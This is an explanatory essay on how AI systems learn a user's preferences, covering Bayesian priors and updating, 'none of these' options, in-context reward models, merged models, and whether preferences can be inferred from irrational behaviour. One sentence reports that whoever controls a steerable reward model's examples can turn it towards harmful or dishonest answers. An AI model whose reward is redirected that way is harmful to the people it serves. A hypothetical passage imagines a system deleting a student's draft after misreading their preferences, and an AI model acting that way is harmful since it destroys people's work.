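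In an invented example, a canteen's assistant gives a new diner a 50 per cent chance of being an omnivore, 30 per cent of being vegetarian and 20 per cent of being vegan. This distribution has an entropy of 1.49 bits. The assistant can offer a choice of burgers or a choice of pizzas. Omnivores pick the bean burger 20 per cent of the time, while vegetarians and vegans pick it 95 per cent of the time. Vegans pick the vegan pizza 95 per cent of the time, and everyone else picks it 10 per cent of the time.

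| Question | Answer | Chance of answer | Eats anything | Vegetarian | Vegan | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | Beef | 42.5% | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Burger | Bean | 57.5% | 17% | 50% | 33% | 1.47 |
| Pizza | Cheese | 73% | 62% | 37% | 1% | 1.05 |
| Pizza | Vegan | 27% | 19% | 11% | 70% | 1.16 |

The burger question leaves 1.01 bits of uncertainty on average and the pizza question leaves 1.08, so their expected gains are 0.48 and 0.41 bits. The assistant should therefore ask about burgers first. The pizza question then has an expected gain of 0.55 bits if the diner picks beans but only 0.06 if the diner picks beef, yet a fixed questionnaire would ask it in both cases.

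*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to news recommendations in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 listed ten features of an article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranked them by importance. The prior centred every feature's weight on zero but gave the important features more spread, so it included GPT-4's guess about which topics divide readers but no guess about which ones they like. A Bayesian model chose the most informative comparison, and GPT-4 turned it into a readable question with examples.

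About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more and sooner than those of versions where GPT-4 chose the comparisons or made the predictions. People also did worse when they had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves. The groups were small, and the study tested only one low-stakes task.

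GPT-4 got much more useful information from open-ended questions than from comparisons, but OPEN's Bayesian model could not use free-form answers. Some participants also complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives a similar example, in which GPT-3.5 followed up on a topic the user liked and then repeated its question.

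A builder can also design all the questions in advance. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, did this for a program that learns a user's taste in images. How informative a comparison is depends on the user's taste, which isn't known at the design stage, so they assumed the user was equally likely to pick any of the four images. GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, with instructions to prefer a style such as watercolour or film noir. The learned model predicted about 60 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy stayed near that level as the researchers cut the training data, whereas accuracy with random questions fell. However, even the smallest training set had 60 choices, which is more than most new users would tolerate.

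### Guessing from age, sex or nationality

A system often knows a new user's age, sex or nationality before anything else. The credit-card data are the best evidence in Agentic-Priors on how much such facts help, because the only personal details in them are age, sex and income. Adding these details raised the survey-based model's accuracy only from 74.1 to 74.5 per cent, so they were almost no help even with the choices of 846 other customers to learn from. The same details lowered the language model's accuracy from 65.9 to 62.7 per cent, presumably because it linked age, sex and income to tastes in ways that real customers did not. These results come from one dataset and one language model, and the public data disguise some features of the cards, which made guessing harder.

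Group averages are a poor guide to individuals' preferences when people within each group differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average preference weight for an aisle seat over a window seat differs by 0.2 between men and women, and that the weights within each sex have a standard deviation of 1. Sex then explains about 1 per cent of the variation, and knowing it provides about 0.007 bits of information about a person's weight. If the overall average is near zero, watching the person choose one seat provides about 0.13 bits, nearly 20 times as much.

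A prior that shifts its centre by 0.1 for each sex and keeps its full spread is accurate but nearly useless. It becomes a stereotype if the shift is too large or the spread too narrow, as if all women wanted the same seat. Ziaei's survey-trained model made the spread too narrow for Nigerians.

Even an accurate group average can be unfair to people who differ from the rest of their group, because its errors fall on them. If the system then offers them only what the group likes, they have no chance to show that they want something else. Bayley and colleagues warn that a learner will act on a language model's biases from its first decision, before feedback can correct them, for example by favouring some groups of immigrants.

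The alternative is to ask the person, preferably about the choice at hand. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes language models that ask open questions or invent examples for the user to judge, some of which the user may not have considered. Asking people what matters to them is less reliable. In Handa and colleagues' study, participants' rankings of the features poorly predicted which articles they chose. A builder will therefore usually learn more by offering two concrete options.

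Questions take up the user's time, and some are more intrusive than a guess. When a system guesses, Bose and colleagues recommend that it tell users that the response rests on inference and let them correct the inferred preferences. To decide whether to use a demographic fact, a builder can compare log-loss with and without it on people outside the training data, and separately check that predictions do not get worse for the least typical members of each group.

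## Updating when a person contradicts the first guess

Some of a new user's choices will contradict the system's first guess about their preferences. How much the system should revise that guess depends on how confident it was and on how much each choice reveals about the user.

### Weighing the guess against the evidence

Suppose a canteen's assistant predicts that a new diner will like spicy food (the numbers here are invented). On a scale where 0 means indifference, its prior for her liking is a normal distribution with mean +2 and variance 1. She tries several spicy dishes and rates them −2 on average. Each rating is her true liking plus random noise with variance 4.

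The prior gives a liking of b a probability proportional to exp(−(b − m)² / 2v), where m is the prior mean and v the prior variance. For n ratings with an average of a and a noise variance of s², the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(b − a)² / 2s²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds their exponents and gives another normal distribution. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

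```
(b − m)/v + n(b − a)/s² = 0

b = (m/v + n·a/s²) / (1/v + n/s²)
```

The second line averages the prior mean and the average rating, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. With one rating, the prior has a precision of 1 and the evidence has a precision of 1/4, so the estimate falls only from 2 to 1.2. With four ratings, the precisions are equal and the estimate is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0.

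| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate after 1 rating | After 4 | After 16 | After 64 | Ratings needed to reach 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 | −1.76 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 16 |
| 0.0625 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1,024 |

The second row has a prior variance of 0.25. In the third, the standard deviation is 16 times too small, and the diner would have to rate a spicy dish every day for nearly three years before the assistant stopped expecting her to like spicy dishes. An error that large is plausible, since Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen their language model's stated ranges by about that factor.

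A wrong centre does less harm than too narrow a prior. If the first row's prior had a mean of +4 instead of +2, the estimate would reach 0 after 8 ratings instead of 4. The number of ratings needed grows in proportion to the error in the centre, but with the square of the factor by which the prior is too narrow. A builder who is unsure how wide to make a prior should therefore make it wider, though the guesses after the first few ratings will be noisier.

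Another weakness of the formula is that the posterior variance, 1 / (1/v + n/s²), doesn't depend on what the ratings were. After four ratings the standard deviation is 0.71, whether the diner has confirmed the guess or contradicted it. If the prior were right, only about 1 diner in 200 would give four ratings that average −2 or lower, or that are equally far off in the other direction. When the ratings do average −2, the assistant concludes that the diner is indifferent and treats both +2 and −2 as very unlikely. But ratings that far from the guess are better evidence that the prior was wrong than that the diner is indifferent.

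### The vegan who voted for Trump

Stuart Russell's example in his interview with 80,000 Hours involves a person's diet and their vote. These are different kinds of facts, so averaging won't reconcile them, but the person's reason for the diet links the two. Suppose a model allows three reasons for being vegan, and has learned from other people how common each reason is and how it affects two further choices. The numbers in this example are also invented.

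| Reason for being vegan | Prior | Chance of voting for Trump | Posterior after the vote | Chance of buying leather | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Health | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Religion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

For the vote, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.035, 0.060 and 0.020. They add up to 0.115, so the model predicted that about one vegan in nine would vote this way. Dividing each product by 0.115 gives the fourth column. Repeating the calculation for a leather purchase, with the fourth column as the prior, gives the last column.

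Her vote for Trump and her leather shoes make health a more likely reason for her vegan diet than ethics. They don't cast doubt on the diet itself, since a health-minded vegan can do both without contradicting herself. A machine planning her dinner should still leave out the cheese, but it can now consider leather gloves for her birthday.

The gain shows in the model's predictions. Before the vote, the model gives a leather purchase a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 27 per cent. After the vote, it gives 50 per cent. A model that treats diet, politics and clothing as independent traits stays at 27 per cent, because it uses the vote as evidence only about politics. A model that uses a normal distribution with a correlation between diet and politics lowers its estimate of how much the person wants to avoid meat, even though that wish was never in question. It can do better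 if the builder adds separate weights for concern for animals and concern for health, so that the vote can change those weights instead.

These calculations depend on estimates of how people with each reason for being vegan vote. If the builder uses a source that exaggerates the politics of ethical vegans, putting their chance of voting for Trump at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the vote alone cuts the probability that this person's reason is ethical to 4 per cent instead of 30. Overconfidence about which tastes go together therefore makes a model change its guess too much, while overconfidence about one person's taste makes it too slow to change. The example also assumes that the vote and the leather are unrelated once the reason is known. If people in ranching country are more likely both to vote for Trump and to wear leather, the model counts some evidence twice.

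### When the true reason is missing

Suppose the woman is vegan only because her husband is and he does the cooking. The builder didn't think of this reason, so its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule will keep it at zero. After the vote and the leather, the model receives four more observations.

| New fact | Chance if ethics | Chance if health | Chance if religion | Probability the model gave it | Likeliest reason afterwards |
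|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys vegan doughnuts most mornings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 21% | Religion, 50% |
| Mentions that she has never been religious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 26% | Health, 68% |
| Drinks cola with most meals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 23% | Ethics, 62% |
| Buys a goose-down coat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 32% | Health, 65% |

At the end, the model gives health a probability of 65 per cent, which looks reasonable. The posterior can't show whether all the reasons on the list predict badly, because it only compares them with each other, and one will always rank highest.

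The table shows two signs of trouble. The leading reason changes with every observation, whereas it usually stops changing when the right reason is on the model's list. The model also keeps assigning low probabilities to what happens. It predicted that all four facts would be true of about 1 such person in 250. Under the true reason, the facts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so all four would be true of about 1 in 11.

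A single surprise means little, since even a good model will give a low probability to some things that happen. The builder has to count all the observations, not just the memorable ones. If a model gives 100 events a probability of about 25 per cent each, roughly 25 of them should happen, and if 60 do, the model is missing something.

### Heavier tails, mixtures and "none of these"

The simplest protection is to reserve some probability for the other assumptions being wrong. For the canteen's diner, the builder can assign 95 per cent of the probability to the original prior and 5 per cent to a much wider normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 4. Each rating then updates the estimate under each distribution and the probability that each distribution is the right one.

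| Standard deviation of the main prior | Estimate after four ratings, main prior only | Estimate with 5 per cent on the wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| 0.0625 | +1.98 | −1.61 |

The improvement is greatest for the overconfident prior. That prior makes ratings around −2 so improbable that four of them raise the probability of the wide distribution from 5 to 96 per cent. Statisticians call a prior that includes such a wide distribution heavy-tailed because it gives more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. Another common choice is Student's t distribution, which is an average of normal distributions of many widths.

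When a person's ratings conflict sharply with the model's first guess, a heavy-tailed prior makes the model follow the ratings, while heavy-tailed noise makes it treat them as flukes and stay near its first guess. To choose between them, the builder has to judge how often people's choices fail to reflect their preferences.

When the population contains distinct groups, such as many people who love spicy food and a minority who can't bear it, the builder can center the extra components on those groups. A few low ratings for spicy dishes then move the estimate of the diner's tastes from the first group to the second, instead of to a point between them that fits hardly anybody. This is the mixture of types that builders use for divided populations, except that preferences still vary within each group.

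For the vegan's reasons, the equivalent is an option called "none of these". It needs its own predictions so that the model can compare it with the other options, and an obvious choice is the behaviour of people in general. Suppose 30 per cent of the public vote for Trump, 60 per cent buy leather, 60 per cent buy a down coat, and 40 per cent fit each of the other three descriptions. If "none of these" starts at 5 per cent, it rises to 14 per cent after the vote and the leather, and to 62 per cent after all six facts. The model still has no information about the husband, but it now treats her reason as more likely than not to be missing from the list, so a system using the model can ask her.

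In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes people doing something similar. An onlooker sees somebody press some buttons on a cash machine and take the money, and assumes that the person is withdrawing cash. If the person then steps back and does it again, the onlooker may wonder whether they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. Then the onlooker notices a camera and realises that the person is acting in a film. That was probably not among the explanations the onlooker had in mind beforehand.

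This last step is much harder for programs. "None of these" can indicate that a model needs another explanation, but it can't supply one. Arcanjo and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a language model could revise the prior when a user's choices contradict it, while a Bayesian learner continues to do the updating. If asked why someone who seemed vegan eats doughnuts and wears goose down, a language model could well suggest that the person has a vegan husband.

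This arrangement can count evidence twice. If the language model writes the new prior after reading the diner's four ratings, and the learner then updates that prior on the same ratings, the effect is close to having eight ratings. In the first example the estimate would go to −0.67 instead of 0, with too small a variance. The builder can avoid this by updating the new prior only on later choices. Alternatively, the language model can generate new reasons while the builder's program scores them on the whole history, with each new reason's starting probability taken from the share reserved for "none of these". An explanation devised to fit past choices will fit them well, so it should be tested on how well it predicts the next few.

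### Updating inside a trained network

The calculations so far use a short list of reasons or a single weight. A reward model for text usually has billions of parameters, and retraining it for every user would be slow. Some researchers therefore use in-context learning, in which a network reads examples as part of its input and adjusts its answer to them without changing its parameters. During training, the network in effect learns how to update its answers from such examples.

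This updating can fail for the people who differ most from those in the training data. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that summarised a person's choices by their average. Suppose two options differ by one unit of a single attribute, and choosing the option with more of it counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1. Under the exponential choice rule, the choices of someone with a preference weight of 1 average 0.46. The average rises to 0.76 for a weight of 2, 0.96 for 4 and 0.999 for 8.

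People who care a lot choose the same option nearly every time, so their averages are close together even when their weights differ. The network can only multiply the average by a fixed amount. If it was trained on people with weights near 1, that amount is about 2.2, and it estimates a weight of 2.1 for a person whose true weight is 4. Observing more of that person's choices doesn't bring the estimate closer to 4.

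Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive networks, but their proof covers only the one-layer network. Ordinary statistical methods can recover the weight from enough varied choices, because how often a person picks the worse option shows how strong the preference is. The explicit Bayesian update has no such limit. The result does show that a network's built-in way of updating may be wrong for unusual people, and that the error may not shrink with more evidence.

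The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard psychological model, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a strong preference. That model leads to a simple relation:

```
difference in utility = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)
```

Choices are again +1 or −1, and time is in the model's own units. A utility difference of 4 gives an average choice of 0.96 and an average time of 0.12, and the formula returns 4.

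In simulations with the small language model GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy from 69 to 88 per cent for people unlike those in the training data. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 93 to 91 per cent. The researchers also used records of 42 people choosing between pairs of lotteries that each paid out one of two foods at random. They treated a small group of these participants as the people unlike those in the training data. For that group, using response times raised accuracy from 58 to 61 per cent after 4 example choices, and from 63 to 71 per cent after 16.

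The theory averages choices and response times over several people who share the same preferences and answer the same questions. A system learning about one user has only one response time for each choice, and that time is noisy. For example, the user may have paused to answer the door. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably.

A network can also output a measure of its uncertainty. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model that takes example comparisons as input. For each new pair of answers, it outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the first is preferred. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, which works like a count of past observations. The training objective rewards predicting the recorded preference and penalises moving away from a uniform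 prior, which treats every probability as equally likely.

Predicting a distribution instead of a single probability helped only when the penalty pulled that distribution towards a prior. The researchers reversed some share of the preferences in the examples they gave the model, then checked whether it chose the reversed side in the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.25 without it. An ordinary reward model trained to read examples had a gap of 0.26.

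That test suits some users better than others. If 30 per cent of a person's choices differ from the rest because she wants something different in those situations, a model should follow both patterns. But if she has one firm preference and those choices are mistakes, the best prediction is always the majority choice, and the test would penalise the model for making it.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark of general answer quality, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with 1 example to 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary reward model with no examples scored 70.2 per cent, so most of the rise only made up for a poor start. More usefully, when Hong and colleagues reversed all the examples so that they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the new direction in up to 89 per cent of cases. A fixed reward model can't do that, but this flexibility also means that anyone who controls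 the examples can turn the model against its training. None of these tests involved individuals, since each dataset represented a single shared standard.

### Updating the weights of a merged model

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the Bayesian calculation outside the network, using a method they call Bayesian pairwise merging. For each task, they trained a library of 16 to 29 versions of a small model, each specialising in one measure of quality. A user compares pairs of outputs, and the program infers a posterior over how much weight the user gives each measure. It then averages the specialised models' parameters, using the posterior means as weights. Before any feedback, all the weights are equal.

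The users were language models playing characters such as an emergency doctor or a librarian. The same model supplied a character's comparisons and judged the results on separate test material. The table shows the percentage of judgments, excluding ties, in which the character preferred the Bayesian merge to a rival method.

| Rival | Radiology summaries, 100 comparisons | 500 | Image captions, 100 | 500 | Stories, 100 | 500 |
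|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Weights fitted without a prior | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Weights that can be negative | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| Principles written by a language model | 74.4 | 88.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 52.6 |

The first row shows that even 100 comparisons from one user improve on a model built for everybody, and the researchers found some gain after only 10. In the second row, characters usually preferred the model whose weights came from their choices alone to the Bayesian model. The prior probably pulled the weights too far towards equality for characters with strong tastes, the same problem as in the diner example but with 16 or more dimensions. However, the Bayesian weights varied less from one sample of a character's choices to another, at least with up to 100 comparisons.

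The third row fits the argument about missing possibilities. The Bayesian method allows only positive weights, so it gives zero probability to a user who dislikes what one of the measures rewards. A method that allows negative weights usually did better, often by a wide margin. That method also combined the specialised models differently, which may account for part of the difference.

Shen and colleagues checked the method's stated uncertainty in simulations that matched its assumptions. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true weights, scaled by how consistently the user chose, 89 per cent of the time after both 10 and 25 comparisons. Intervals based on the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide. So the stated uncertainty was accurate in these simulations, but 25 comparisons had hardly reduced it. Extra comparisons give no information about two measures if the outputs never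 differ on them, so the number of comparisons is a poor guide to how much the program has learned. The evidence from people is slight, because the only human test used one annotator, an author of the paper, who played two roles.

### Explicit updating or a prompt

Putting the user's past choices in a language model's prompt and asking it to predict the next one takes much less work than explicit Bayesian updating. Arcanjo and colleagues compared the two methods, giving both the same description of the user and the same choices. On four of the seven datasets, the prompted model fell further behind the Bayesian learner as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it improved about as fast but started lower.

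The explicit learner was slower than it could have been because its prior had no links between tastes. When the researchers added the links found in a full survey, it learned faster on six of the seven datasets. On four of them, it finished within about 1 point of a model whose prior came entirely from the survey. As in the vegan example, a choice about one thing is more informative when the model's prior links it to other tastes.

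In the last row of Shen and colleagues' table, a language model read a character's choices, wrote down the principles they seemed to follow, and added them to the prompt of the equally weighted model. With 100 comparisons, these principles did slightly better than the Bayesian merge on captions and stories, but with 500 they did worse on all three tasks. Hong and colleagues also found that a prompted language model tracked the share of reversed examples less closely than their trained one did.

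Together these results favour explicit updating when there is a lot of evidence in a fixed form. In a Bayesian calculation, every choice counts for a definite amount and the order of the choices makes no difference. Neither property is guaranteed when a language model is given the choices in a prompt, but a prompt can include evidence that doesn't fit the fixed form. If the woman with the goose-down coat mentions that her husband does the cooking, a language model can use the remark at once, whereas a Bayesian learner with three reasons has no way to represent it. The comparison may also not hold for stronger systems, since Arcanjo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter open model with its reasoning mode turned off. A sensible combination is to use the language model to turn what people say into candidate reasons, and the explicit learner to update the probability of each reason.

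### How people update about each other

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that people revise their views of one another using something close to the Bayesian calculation. In their Utility Bayesian Model, an observer has a prior over how much another person values their own payoff and other people's, and updates it after each choice that person makes.

The researchers first ran the model on 945 pairs of simulated players for 24 rounds each. Observers with wide priors moved halfway to the truth sooner than those with narrow ones, as the formula for precision predicts. Observers learned more slowly when players chose erratically. For observers with narrow priors, the correlation between estimated and true generosity by the last rounds was 0.93 when they watched the most consistent players and 0.80 when they watched the most erratic ones. For observers with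 wider priors, the figures were about 0.94 and 0.84.

In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer characters divide payoffs between themselves and another player, then predicted each character's next choice. One character maximised the combined payoff, one maximised its own, one tried to get more than the other player, and one harmed itself. A single choice rarely identified a character, since several could make the same one. For example, three of the four would choose an option that gave them 4 points and took 2 from the other player.

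Stanley and colleagues scored each model by its total log-loss on the students' 13,280 predictions, where lower is better. Their own model scored 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never learned from observation and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice. They also tried more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types, such as selfish or competitive. The best of these scored about 8,470, only slightly better than the roughly 9,200 that a model would score by always giving both options 50 per cent.

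The models with types are misspecified in the same way as the list of reasons for veganism. Each gives zero probability to every combination of motives that falls between its types, and the students' predictions evidently reflected such combinations. The model whose prior exactly matched the real mix of characters had the worst score, 17,381. That prior would have been ideal for predicting the characters, but the students couldn't have known the mix and started out much less certain. They also differed in how open they were to changing their beliefs. When the researchers fitted a prior to each student, some priors were so narrow that the students' estimated beliefs ended close to where they began.

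The experiment doesn't show how people handle contradictions, because the computer characters always behaved consistently. In a second experiment, 73 students made real choices and predicted one another's. They correctly expected others to put themselves first. But they also expected people to dislike being behind more than being ahead, and on average the choices showed the reverse. Their general prior about human preferences was therefore wrong on one point, even about fellow students.

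## Telling a preference from a mistake or a change of mind

In January a woman tells her digital assistant that she wants to stop smoking, and in March she buys cigarettes. She may have always preferred to smoke and said otherwise to be agreeable, she may still want to stop but have given in, or she may have changed her mind. If the assistant only has to predict her shopping, it hardly matters which explanation is true, because she will probably buy more cigarettes in any case. If it shops for her, the explanation matters because it affects whether the assistant should buy them.

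Suppose she then asks a friend to keep the packet and give her one cigarette a day. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of buying | Posterior after buying | Chance of asking the friend | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has always preferred to smoke | 0.25 | 0.90 | 28% | 0.05 | 9% |
| She wants to stop but gives in | 0.50 | 0.70 | 44% | 0.30 | 82% |
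| She has changed her mind | 0.25 | 0.90 | 28% | 0.05 | 9% |

The purchase is weak evidence because smokers of every kind buy cigarettes. The request to the friend is much stronger evidence, because a contented smoker has little reason to make her own smoking harder. Neither fact shows whether she has always preferred to smoke or has recently changed her mind, but the assistant can do her shopping without knowing which.

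Stuart Russell makes the same distinction between what people do and what they prefer. In *Human Compatible*, he describes the Go champion Lee Sedol, who made losing moves against the program AlphaGo. Lee wanted to win but could not see far enough ahead, so nobody should conclude from his moves that he wanted to lose. That inference is easy because everyone knows the aim of Go, but the assistant isn't told what the smoker wants. The table works only because its likelihoods are based on the assumption that people who want to stop sometimes give in and sometimes take precautions.

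### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can supply that assumption. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including the errors. A pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

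The proof unrealistically assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even with this advantage, every pair in this table fits the smoker's behavior perfectly.

| Reward | Planner | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| R | Pursues the reward sensibly | She buys cigarettes because she likes smoking |
| −R | Pursues the opposite of the reward | She hates smoking and reliably does the reverse of what she wants |
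| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | She has no preferences, only habits |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Everything she does, including dropping her lighter, is exactly what she wanted |

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour. More evidence cannot help, since pairs that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever is observed. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions, but a machine that acts on somebody's preferences cannot ignore the difference between the reward functions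 R and −R, because it will do opposite things for each. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When theories fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits the smoker, a few extra instructions can run the planner on the reward to get her policy, then turn that policy into a pair in which she has no preferences, only habits, or one in which she wanted everything she did. The programs for these absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits.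 Turning a sensible pair into its opposite also adds very little length, since it takes only a minus sign on the reward and another on the planner.

This does not show that the absurd pairs are shorter than the sensible one. That would require the sensible pair to be much longer than the simplest pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair must record the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a sensible pair must specify which ones count as irrational.

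These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If people really do work by pursuing wants with imperfect reasoning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the sensible pair, and each absurd pair would then be a little longer. Under the standard simplicity prior, every extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a gap of only ten bits would make an absurd pair about a thousand times less likely. Nobody has shown that such a gap exists. The gap between R and −R is also likely to be small, so the prior would give little protection against a machine that pursues the reverse of what someone wants.

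Preferences may still be learnable despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. The paper calls these normative assumptions.

The theorem also considers only what a person does, not how they decide. In the paper's example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have them. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does. Her reward in one case is exactly the negative of her reward in the other. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell whether she was counting cards or watching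 Bob. But the observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents what, which is itself a hard problem.

### Building in known weaknesses

The most direct reply to the theorem is to put particular human weaknesses into the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They begin with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and note that a model may predict such a person well and still misidentify what the person values. Their model of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting:

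```
present value of an outcome = utility / (1 + k × delay)
```

Suppose that a cigarette gives the woman 4 units of pleasure at once and does her 10 units of harm two days later, and that k is 1 per day (invented numbers again). With the packet in her hand, the pleasure counts for 4 and the harm for only 10/3, or 3.3, so she smokes. When she considers a cigarette a week away, the pleasure counts for 4/8, or 0.5, and the harm for 10/10, or 1, so she would rather not have it. A single set of utilities explains both her resolution and her purchase, without assuming that she was insincere or changed her mind.

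Among people who discount in this way, Evans and colleagues distinguish the naive, who do not foresee the temptation, from the sophisticated, who do. In their small grid world, the naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The smoker who gives her packet to a friend is sophisticated in this sense.

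The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is only slightly above even odds, though it rises if the builder assumes that large random errors are unlikely.

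The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. The participants rated temptation as the best explanation, but they had already seen the agent go to the café twice, which made that answer easier to reach. Their agreement with the model shows that it makes the same assumption as ordinary observers, and under the theorem someone has to provide that assumption. The agreement does not show that the undiscounted utilities are what the agent "really" wants. A builder could instead assume that people are entitled to care more about today, in which case the doughnut was not a mistake.

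A weakness that the builder knows about can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever reward lies beyond it, so the choice reveals nothing about which reward the person wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

### Learning the weaknesses from data

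Modelling the wrong human bias can be worse than modelling none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as most people do. A system that can explain behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

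The researchers therefore tried to learn the planner itself, representing it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They trained it on a simulated person's behaviour, then held it fixed and searched for the reward function that best explained new behaviour. Because of the theorem, they had to make assumptions. In both versions of the method, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. In one, they also assumed that the true rewards were known for some tasks, as they are for Go. In the other, they also assumed that the person was fairly close to rational, which rules out the explanation that the person wants the opposite of everything they pursue.

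The simulated people included naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner, and others who were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Learning the planner led to better guesses about rewards than assuming the wrong weakness did. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which worsened the guesses far more than learning the planner improved them. An exact model of a rational person usually worked better, even when it was slightly wrong. Shah and colleagues concluded that builders need something between a fixed list of weaknesses and a planner learned entirely from data. Networks that plan more accurately could change this result.

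### What counts as a mistake

The remaining choice is which assumptions to add. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows why this choice matters, using two conclusions that can both fit all the evidence. A machine might reasonably conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not need it. It might also conclude that people want heroin, since anyone who tried it would behave as though they wanted more, and that not trying it is a mistake.

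Trusting what people want after they have tried something works well for olives but gives the wrong answer for heroin. Trusting what they want beforehand gives the right answer for heroin, but it would stop anyone from acquiring a taste. The builder could do better by combining the rules, counting a later preference only if the person, before trying the thing, would have accepted becoming someone who wants it. That fits the smoker who asks for help to lose her craving. But it requires judging which of her wishes should override the others, and she may not have an opinion about that.

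Asking people what they want on reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because statements are also behaviour, and we can explain any statement by assuming a perverse enough planner. But we need only the mild extra assumption that people are usually sincere when they have no reason not to be.

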